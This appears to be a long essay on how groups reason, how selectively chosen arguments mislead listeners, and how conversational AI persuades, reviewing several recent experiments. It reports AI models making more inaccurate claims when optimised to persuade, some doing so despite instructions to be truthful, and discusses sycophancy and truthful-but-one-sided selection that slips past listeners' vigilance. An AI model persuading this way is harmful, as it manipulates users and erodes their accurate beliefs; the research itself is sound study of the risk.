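Suppose five people each think a claim has a 60 percent chance of being true. Each knows one argument for it and one against, and all ten arguments are independent. Each argument in favour doubles the odds of the claim, and each argument against halves them. If the five shared everything, the new arguments would cancel out and they would all stay at 60 percent. If they mention only the arguments in favour, each person hears four new ones, and the odds rise from 1.5 to 24, a probability of 96 percent. Every argument they heard was sound, and their only mistake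 was to assume that the others had said everything they knew.

Polarization is probably more common outside the laboratory than Mercier and Sperber imply. They stress that debates among people who agree are somewhat artificial, because such people would not normally debate unless researchers, committees or courts made them. Discussion does often make members' views less extreme when they disagree. But like-minded people also talk about politics by choice, and they can exchange supporting reasons without having a debate.

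Groups can also fail because members don't share what only they know. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of Ann. Beth has four points in her favour, but each person knows only one, and each knows a different one. Ann looks better to everyone, by two points to one, although Beth would win by four to two if they pooled what they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups often choose the wrong candidate.

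The theory can explain part of this. A member who prefers Ann has little reason to mention the point in favour of Beth, since it would weaken his own case. But whatever reasoning is for, groups would tend to neglect facts that only one member knows even if nobody was biased, because fewer people can raise them. If each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one will come up 30 percent of the time.

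Disagreement also helps groups solve hidden profiles. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave one to 135 groups of three, who had to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that started out disagreeing did better, even when no member initially preferred the right candidate. They also discussed the case more intensively, as we would expect from the argumentative theory.

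Deference to status is harder for the theory to explain. If listeners judge arguments on their merits, senior or dominant members should have more influence only when their arguments are better. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence that groups judge how clever members are by the quality of their arguments, rather than judging arguments by how clever the speaker seems. But other studies have found that dominant people have more influence. This can happen even if nobody misjudges an argument, because members with the right answer may keep quiet, as the unsure solvers did.

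### Disagreement, a shared interest and reasons people can check

A group that wants to benefit from discussion should therefore include people who disagree. Disagreement also makes it efficient for members to divide the work of finding arguments. Mercier cites research on citizens' panels, which work better when groups are not too large and members face one another and take turns to speak. He also reports that better arguments generally changed more minds, although in some cases repetition seemed to matter more than quality.

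Discussion can persuade people when a message can't, perhaps because they can answer back. Mercier reports that messages in favour of flu vaccination were largely ineffective, while discussions with experts significantly increased support for it. The studies differed in other ways too, so the contrast only suggests this explanation.

Members also need some shared interest in the answer, even if only that everyone would be better off with accurate beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* likewise concludes that discussion seems to help when a group has common incentives but disagrees about something. Without a common interest, speakers may withhold useful information, and listeners have good reason to doubt what they hear. For example, someone selling a used car may not tell the buyer about a faulty gearbox, even if they argue about the price.

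Some evidence suggests that people can learn without this shared interest. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced face-to-face discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict. The participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this mainly to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs.

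This result shows that groups can find a right answer without arguing. But participants could tell from their payoffs how well they were doing. People who argue about immigration or the death penalty get no such feedback and can rely only on one another's reasons, so the members' interests may still matter in a debate.

The members must also be able to check those reasons. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave schoolchildren a difficult physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, the speed at which something turns. More of the children had the wrong answer after discussing the problem than before. Trouche and colleagues reasonably argue that the children did not fail to recognise good arguments, because children without the concept of angular speed could have had sensible arguments for the wrong answer.

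## What a strong argument proves when the speaker could argue either side

Someone who talks to only one persuader has nobody else to supply the arguments he leaves out. She hears his argument but not how he found it, which affects how much the argument proves.

Suppose a friend looks into a question with an open mind, comes across one argument and passes it on. A stranger decides what he wants you to believe, goes through a hundred arguments and passes on the one that sounds best. The two arguments could be the same word for word, but the friend's is much better evidence.

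### Searching for one good argument

A hypothetical model with made-up probabilities shows how large the difference can be. A candidate argument for a claim has a 30 percent chance of looking strong to the receiver if the claim is true, and a 5 percent chance if it is false. The persuader tries *n* independent candidates and shows her one that looks strong, or keeps quiet if he finds none.

When the claim is true, each candidate has a 70 percent chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of them looks strong is 1 − 0.70^*n*. When it is false, the chance is 1 − 0.95^*n*. The likelihood ratio of a strong argument is therefore

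[1 − (1 − 0.30)^*n*] / [1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*].

The last column of the table gives the correct probability for a receiver who initially gave the claim a 20 percent chance of being true.

| Candidates tried | Finds a strong argument if the claim is true | Finds one if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 | 38% |
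| 100 | nearly 100% | 99% | about 1 | 20% |

A receiver who doesn't allow for the persuader's search will apply the ratio of 6 every time and rate each claim 60 percent likely to be true. If the persuader tried a hundred candidate arguments, only about 20 percent of the claims she rates this way will be true. The search raises the rate at which false claims pass from 5 to 99 percent, so checking arguments no longer benefits her under the payoff inequality for listeners. The persuader can do this without lying, because every argument he shows may have true premises.

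A receiver rarely knows *n*, the number of candidates the persuader tried. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he tried one and a 10 percent chance that he tried a hundred. The likelihood ratio of a strong argument is then only about 2.6, because persuaders who try a hundred candidates almost always find a strong one. Even this small suspicion of one-sided selection removes more than half the force of an honest speaker's argument.

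The model probably overestimates what a large search can achieve. A hundred arguments for the same conclusion will share many premises, so they will tend to look strong or weak together, and trying all of them may be no better than trying ten independent ones. Also, if Mercier and Sperber are right that people usually offer the first passable reason they think of, then *n* is small in most conversations, and taking a strong argument at face value does little harm.

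### An opponent who searches as hard

Now suppose an opponent argues that the claim is false. Each of his arguments has a 30 percent chance of looking strong if he is right and a 5 percent chance if he is wrong. He tries as many arguments as the persuader does, and his results are independent of the persuader's.

| Candidates tried by each side | Only the right side has a strong argument | Only the wrong side has one | Both have one | Neither has one |
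|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 1% | 39% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | almost never | 99.4% | almost never |

If each side tries ten candidates and only the persuader has a strong argument, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9718 × 0.5987) / (0.4013 × 0.0282) ≈ 51.

When the speaker gives a strong argument and the opponent finds none, the receiver's confidence in the claim rises from 20 to 93 percent. Without an opponent, the same argument would have raised it only to 38 percent. The difference arises because the opponent would probably have found a strong argument if the claim were false. When both sides have a strong argument, the two cancel out and her confidence stays at 20 percent.

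A moderate amount of searching by each side helps a receiver who hears both. If each side considers only one candidate argument, neither has a strong one to show her about two times in three. But with a hundred candidates each, both sides almost always have a strong argument, so she learns almost nothing from the debate.

Unequal searches are more likely to mislead the receiver. Suppose the persuader tries a hundred candidate arguments and the opponent tries one, and both present a strong argument. The receiver should count this exchange as evidence against the persuader rather than as a draw, because the persuader would have found a strong argument in nearly any case, whereas the opponent found one on the first try. The likelihood ratio is about 6 against the persuader, so she should lower her probability that the persuader's claim is true from 20 to 4 percent.

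### Ranking arguments by strength

So far the receiver can tell only whether an argument looks strong. A search would mislead her less if she could also tell how strong it was. The economist Paul Milgrom gave this kind of ranking an exact meaning in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He proved that one observation is better news than another, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, if and only if its likelihood ratio is higher.

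Suppose one in three of the strong-looking arguments for true claims is exceptional, but only one in fifty of those for false claims. A candidate argument then has a 10 percent chance of being exceptional if the claim is true and a 0.1 percent chance if it is false. The persuader again tries a hundred candidates and shows the receiver his best.

A persuader who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly find an exceptional argument if the claim is true, and has about a 10 percent chance of finding one if it is false. An exceptional argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10, and raises the receiver's confidence in the claim from 20 to 72 percent. A merely good argument counts heavily against the claim, because the persuader would almost certainly have found a better one if the claim were true.

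This protection weakens as the search grows. After a thousand candidates, the ratio for an exceptional argument falls to about 1.6. The ratio would never fall if false claims had no exceptional arguments. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, because no amount of searching will produce a proof of a false statement. For most disputed questions, nobody knows how the best arguments for false claims compare with the best for true ones.

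The receiver may also misjudge the strength of arguments in ways that favour the persuader, because he keeps the arguments that look strongest to her, and these will include the ones she overrates most. The Nijmegen students who failed to notice poor evidence for an exam's benefits would have rated a flawed argument and a sound one about equally strong.

### Disclosure to a sceptical receiver

Receivers can also learn from what a speaker leaves out. In the model with ten candidates, the persuader finds no strong argument for 3 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones. A receiver who knew that he had searched and found none should lower her probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

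Economists have studied this kind of inference since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Milgrom published models of sellers who can hide facts but can't misstate them. In Milgrom's "persuasion game", a salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to report. He can't misreport any, perhaps because the buyer can check them in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

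Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of running costs. Suppose that furnaces have efficiency ratings of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally common, and that only the salesman knows a furnace's rating. If buyers took silence to mean an average furnace, with a rating of 2.5, salesmen with a 3 or a 4 would gain by showing the rating. Buyers would then realise that a silent salesman had a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so salesmen with a 2 would show theirs as well. In the end only a salesman with a 1 has no reason to show his rating, so buyers take silence to mean a 1.

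The salesman's bias does not hurt the buyer here, because she assumes the worst about anything he withholds. But the result needs strong assumptions. She must be able to check the facts, detect that he is withholding some, and know which way he wants to influence her, and disclosing facts must not itself burden him.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a buyer who isn't sure that the seller has any information. If a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result. Suppose that half of all furnaces are efficient and that one test in five is inconclusive. Out of 100 sellers, 40 will show a good result. Of the 60 who stay silent, 40 have bad results and 20 have none, and 10 of those 20 have efficient furnaces. A silent seller therefore has a 17 percent chance of having an efficient furnace. The paper concludes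 more generally that sellers always withhold some information in such markets.

Persuasion by argument is even further from the ideal case. A buyer can ask to see the furnace's rating, but a receiver has no list of the arguments the persuader considered and dropped. She can be sceptical about what he left out only if she has some idea of how hard he searched for arguments.

### Competing interested parties

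Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between biased speakers brings out the truth, as people often assume it does in courts and a free press. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition if she knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants, because she can use the sceptical reasoning of the furnace buyer. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, though it can make up for her naivety if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

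According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full revelation requires that, whatever the truth turns out to be, some speaker both wants the receiver to know it and has the proof. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom*, the argument that litigation leads to the truth assumes that both parties are equally well informed and have access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth.

In the two-sided search, the opposed parties worked equally hard, but when each searched a hundred candidate arguments, the receiver learned almost nothing because the arguments only looked strong. In Milgrom and Roberts's setting, only the side with the truth can produce facts that settle the matter. Competition works much less well when both sides can produce something that looks like such a fact.

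Adding speakers can even leave the receiver worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that this can happen when disclosing facts is costly, because a speaker may reveal less when he expects others to reveal more.

### Persuading a judge who knows what you are doing

A speaker can also benefit from choosing what evidence to gather, even when he hides nothing and the receiver understands his motives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires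 him to report the full outcome.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three out of every seven innocent defendants. The probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5.

This is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

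She has reasoned correctly, but the investigation has not made her verdicts more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 of 100 cases. Now she acquits 40 defendants, all of them innocent, and convicts 60, half of them guilty, so she is again right in 70 cases. Good reasoning keeps her from doing worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor, but he gets all the benefit of the evidence.

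This result holds only if the judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation, the prosecutor cannot hide or distort the outcome, and both start with the same beliefs. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision switches abruptly when her belief in guilt reaches 50 percent. He would gain nothing if his reward rose steadily with her belief, because Bayes' rule requires her average belief to stay at 30 percent.

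Being able to run experiments in secret can hurt a persuader, but only if the receiver suspects that he can. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, and can then secretly run others and choose which results to show. The receiver doesn't know how many more he can run. If she is uncertain enough about this, and selective disclosure would tempt him even after the experiment that would otherwise suit him best, he does worse than a sender who can't hide anything.

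### Refusing to be moved

A receiver who can't tell an honest argument from one the speaker searched for to support a chosen side might decide to ignore all arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* for subjects whose arguments a person can't assess.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever agreed with Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other eccentric authors. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilisation or to giant waves from a meteor strike. All of them seemed to have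 proved their case, though at most one could be right.

He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed. If someone now gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He justifies this with Bayes' rule, since an argument proves nothing if a false one would have sounded equally convincing.

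In the selection model, this is right when the persuader has tried a hundred candidates, but too strict when the persuader has tried ten, since a receiver should then still move from 20 to 38 percent. Alexander also goes further than Bayes' rule allows when he says he won't admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, because a receiver who keeps her prior still gives the claim a 20 percent chance.

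Reading several incompatible theories was probably the best part of his method, because it showed him that false ones often convinced him. It does not show exactly how often, since he may have chosen unusually persuasive authors, but anyone can do the same on a subject where they suspect they are easy to convince.

Alexander himself applies the policy mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people are right to apply it much more widely, because otherwise politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything. He sees a similar caution in doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until the medical establishment has tested them repeatedly, because many published findings are wrong.

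Alexander admits some of the policy's costs. In certain circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, so people who reject whatever sounds weird will keep their false beliefs along with their true ones. The few people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become followers of Velikovsky, or even terrorists, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

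Another problem with ignoring arguments is that the receiver must choose whom to trust instead. Alexander does well by trusting archaeologists, but someone who trusts a cult leader will do badly, and because she ignores arguments, nobody will be able to talk her out of it.

### Why vigilance might be enough

Mercier worries much less than Alexander that people can be argued into anything. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls the checks people make on what they are told "open vigilance", because he thinks their main function is to let people accept more information. On this view, strong arguments ought to change minds.

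Mercier thinks the main problem today is that people reject accurate information. Nearly everyone who refuses vaccines or believes an election was fraudulent has heard the correct account and dismissed it. He considers this partly reasonable, since people receive so many messages from sources they can't identify or question. With friends and colleagues, he says, people mostly change their minds when they should.

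Wiblin asks whether minds that evolved for small communities can cope with modern persuasion, and compares the problem with people's appetite for junk food. Mercier replies that even overweight people eat only about 10 percent more calories than they should, despite all the cheap food around them. The comparison only partly supports him, because that 10 percent is enough to make people overweight, and small errors in judging arguments could also add up.

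According to Wiblin, Mercier thinks most stories about AI making misinformation radically worse are nonsense. But the interview took place before the largest experiments on persuasion by conversational AI, and Mercier expects people to be most open to changing their minds in conversation. Unlike a leaflet or a television advertisement, an AI system can answer objections.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford discusses two large studies of political persuasion in which most of the effect came from evidence and argument. He thinks this is good news for human rationality, because AI systems persuade in much the same way as people do, so people's existing defences still apply. People would have no defence if the systems had discovered secret phrases or psychological tricks that could change anyone's mind.

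Stafford considers the objection that each side will use AI systems to find, distort or invent facts, until facts lose their value. He replies that people will stop trusting systems that turn out to be unreliable, and that a system can't persuade people who don't trust it. Books full of lies have existed for centuries without giving their writers the power to make anyone believe anything. People who meet a persuasive system will also hear from the other side, especially during an election, and in the long run whoever has the case that best fits reality has the advantage.

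This reply works better against invented facts than against selected ones. Receivers can catch a false statement, and the system's reputation suffers when they do. But if a system searches through true statements and shows only those that favour one side, someone who checks each statement shown will find no mistakes and may trust the system more. Hearing the other side would help only if it had searched about as hard, and if the searches were not so thorough that both sides could always find something in their favour.

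### How a helpful system could get past vigilance

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that conversational AI may get past epistemic vigilance without lying. He describes vigilance as a search for reasons to doubt, in which people provisionally accept what they hear if nothing arouses suspicion. They rely on cues that are informative when the speaker is human. Someone who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, and someone who gives you patient attention usually cares about you, because both take effort.

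An AI system produces fluent and attentive answers with almost no effort. Maynard calls this fluency and attentiveness "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really is fluent and helpful, but listeners can't infer from them what they could infer from the same qualities in a person. People have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts because they can see that boasting takes little effort and that the advertiser wants their money. The system's answers, by contrast, look as though they took effort, respond to the particular person, and come from something with no apparent stake in the matter.

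Maynard suggests four ways this could weaken vigilance. Fluency makes statements feel true, and warmth without any stakes can create trust. People may rely on the system that gave an answer to evaluate it. Finally, training that rewards systems for pleasing their users can make them sycophantic. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others.

In the selection model, Maynard's mechanisms would make false claims look strong more often even if the persuader tried only one argument. Easy access to arguments may be an honest non-signal. A person who has a good answer to every objection has usually studied the subject for years, and listeners might assume the same of a system that could have argued the other side equally well.

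Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis. He considers systems designed to be useful and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. He allows that bypassing vigilance may do no harm when the information is accurate, as when someone who can't afford a lawyer gets sound legal advice. He also notes that people learn much of their vigilance, as they learned to distrust advertising, so they might in time learn how much weight to give an AI system's fluency.

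In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) worries about who supplies people with arguments, even though he accepts Mercier's view that people are vigilant and doubts that AI will ever be far more persuasive than humans. He also finds nothing irrational in changing your mind about taxes after hearing good arguments from a chatbot.

McKenna compares AI persuaders to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who were reputed to be "arguers for hire". A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is acceptable, depending on what the user asks. He takes it as a truism that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. People can't think of all these arguments themselves, so they depend on what he calls a marketplace of arguments, in which discussion partners, universities, think tanks and the media supply a roughly representative sample of them.

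An AI system can produce huge numbers of arguments, and only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. McKenna fears that these companies could decide which arguments most people hear. This would be a problem even if the companies meant well and every argument was good. The problem resembles the unequal search, in which one side tries a hundred candidate arguments and the other tries one, and individual receivers would find it hard to notice.

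*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* describes a further danger, assuming that AI will become far more persuasive than people and may not be reliably truthful. You have what philosophers call an undercutting defeater when you learn that your grounds for a belief don't support it, but you have no new reason to think it false. Someone who learns that a system could have convinced her of the opposite has this kind of defeater for whatever it taught her, including what was true. If such systems were everywhere, she might have one for a large share of her beliefs.

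### Rational persuasion or manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast persuasion with manipulation, and a selective but truthful speaker seems to do some of both. McKenna uses a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude when he gets her to adopt it only by giving her reasons, she adopts it because she recognises some of those reasons, and he intends all of this. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no intentions, so he applies the definition to the people who deploy them.

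This definition does not require the persuader to believe his conclusion or to mention the reasons against it. Barbara knows that Steve's employer sends him to New York, but she cites the trips to Andy as a sign that Steve has a girlfriend. Her premise is true, and she intends it to persuade Andy. She seems to satisfy the definition, unless a "reason" must support the conclusion even for someone who knows what Barbara knows.

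Many people would nevertheless say that Barbara has manipulated Andy. Her behavior seems wrong because her argument relies on Andy's assumption that she isn't hiding anything important. If she told him about the New York office, the argument would lose most of its force.

A defence lawyer also presents only one side, but the jurors know this is her job and expect to hear from the prosecutor. They can roughly allow for her selection, so her argument does not depend on their having a false belief about how she chose it. This suggests that selective argument is manipulative to the extent that it would lose its force if the receiver learned how the persuader had selected it.

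By this test, an AI system that openly argues for one side can be a fair advocate, but it can be manipulative if it uses the same words while posing as a neutral adviser. But the disclosure has to be informative. Receivers can learn which side the system is on from a label that reads "this system is trying to persuade you", but not whether it considered one argument or a thousand.

The receiver may be blameless in either case. McKenna is right that changing your mind in response to a chatbot's arguments can be rational, because rationality depends on how well you respond to the evidence you have. But how the persuader chose an argument is also evidence, and a receiver who has no hint of it can respond rationally and still end up 60 percent confident when she should be 20 percent confident.

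### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Evidence about what persuades people could settle much of this dispute. If Stafford is right, AI systems should lose most of their influence when their arguments are poor, however fluent and friendly they sound. If Maynard is right, fluency and a source with no apparent stake in the outcome should make a weak argument considerably more persuasive.

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. This is some evidence against the idea that AI evades people's vigilance. But being more critical does not always improve judgment. If suspicion made people half as likely to accept true and false claims alike, they would believe fewer falsehoods, but the claims they accepted would be no more likely to be true than before.

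Stafford's forecast that people will stop trusting unreliable systems depends on whether they find out when a system has misled them. They may find out quickly if it recommends a bad restaurant, but perhaps never if it gives them a one-sided view of trade policy. McKenna's concern depends on whether people hear from several independent persuaders or mainly from systems that a few companies control.

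The most direct evidence would come from having the same persuader argue both sides of many questions. If listeners fully accounted for the persuader choosing the best arguments for its side, they would on average move towards the truth whichever side it argued, because they would take a weak case from a determined persuader as a sign that it had nothing better. If the persuader could regularly move people in whichever direction it chose, they would not be fully accounting for that selection.

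## How AI systems persuade with many factual claims

In several recent experiments, researchers assigned an AI system one side of a political question and had it argue that side with thousands of people, so the results show how people respond to a persuader whose conclusion was fixed before it looked for arguments.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chat by text with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They told the model to argue for one of 707 political positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

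The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in percentage points, between the average agreement of people after a model had tried to persuade them and that of a control group. If the control group averages 50 and the other group averages 60, the effect is 10 points. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

As Mercier would expect, conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had an effect of 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was 3.6 points larger.

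### Facts compared with other strategies

The researchers randomly varied the strategy each model was told to use. Some models told stories or appealed to the listener's moral values. Others tried deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning that relies on listening and drawing out the other person's experiences. Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction, though they might work better for a human speaker, whom people may see as more empathetic.

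Personalization made little difference. The researchers gave models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, but their experiments were much smaller.

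To find out why the factual strategy worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across strategies, they estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, which would be about 4.5 points for 15 more claims.

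The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is so wide partly because the calculation compares averages for only a few strategies. The strategies also differed in more than the number of claims, since telling a story is a different way of arguing from listing statistics.

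Hackenburg and colleagues also tried something close to a one-sided search for arguments. They trained a second model, a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.32 points, from 7.3, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to help much.

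Selection may still be harmful even though this gain is small. A model told to argue for one side leaves out the case for the other in all 12 replies, so the most important selection happens before the reward model compares the replies.

### More claims, less accuracy

Most of what the models said was accurate. A language model with web access checked 466,769 of their claims and rated 81 percent as more accurate than inaccurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive models and strategies tended to be the least accurate. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

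Training had a similar effect. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 points lower. The reward model also made the open-source models slightly less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a persuader combining the most effective settings would have an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, whereas the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. Listeners would therefore hear roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about sixteen true claims instead of five.

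The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of ones it knows well. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. Experiments that assign an AI system to argue for a true or a false conclusion test this more directly.

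### Voters in three countries

If much of an AI system's persuasiveness comes from facts, it should become less persuasive when it can't use them. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. They had people talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

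The American experiment involved more than 2,300 people. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested in the two previous elections. Effects were larger among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Scientific American reports that the largest effect came from a separate experiment with 500 people about legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts.

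Instructing some of the models not to use facts and evidence cut their persuasive effect by more than half (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). According to one summary of the *Nature* paper, the drop was more than 50 percent in Canada and about 78 percent in Poland.

Together, the two studies make a good case that factual content matters. Persuasion rose in one when researchers asked the model for more facts, and fell in the other when they barred it from using facts. But the drop may instead have occurred because a model that can't cite evidence sounds evasive when a voter asks for some.

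In the American results, the model moved Trump voters towards Harris and Harris voters towards Trump. Each group may have known little that favoured the other candidate, so both could have moved by learning something true. The results therefore do not show that voters failed to allow for the model's one-sidedness. A clearer test would try to move the same kind of voter in both directions on the same question.

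Nature Asia reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this evidently did not cancel the effect, but we can't tell from this how much more the models would have persuaded people who did not know.

Models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that they did so despite explicit instructions to be truthful. In the United States, the less accurate model, which supported Trump, was also less persuasive, though the candidates differed in many other ways.

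### AI against expert persuaders

An AI system can write a long, detailed reply almost instantly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether this ability gives AI an advantage over people who are unusually good at arguing. They ran four studies with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy positions, and the AI systems had instructions to rely on information. Listeners weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

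| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
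| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. In Study 1 they were still 4.6 points less persuasive than the AI. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

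For Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten the debaters. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily have been chance. Their deficit shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The starting figure is higher than the 4.6 above because it comes from a separate comparison within each study.)

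The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. The constrained AI wrote about 55 words per reply and took about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

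The AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater when it had to work at a debater's pace, and more persuasive when it didn't. Mercier and Sperber say people are lazy about arguments because good ones take effort to find. That effort limits even a well-prepared debater, who has to choose which two or three points are worth typing, while an AI system has almost no reason to leave out a supporting point.

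The comparison covers only strangers communicating by text, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material. A doctor or an old friend might do much better, especially in person. The studies ended in May 2026 and tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not test later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could be more persuasive, more accurate or both.

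### Donations and lasting effects

People can say they agree with something without acting on it, so listeners in Study 4 could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

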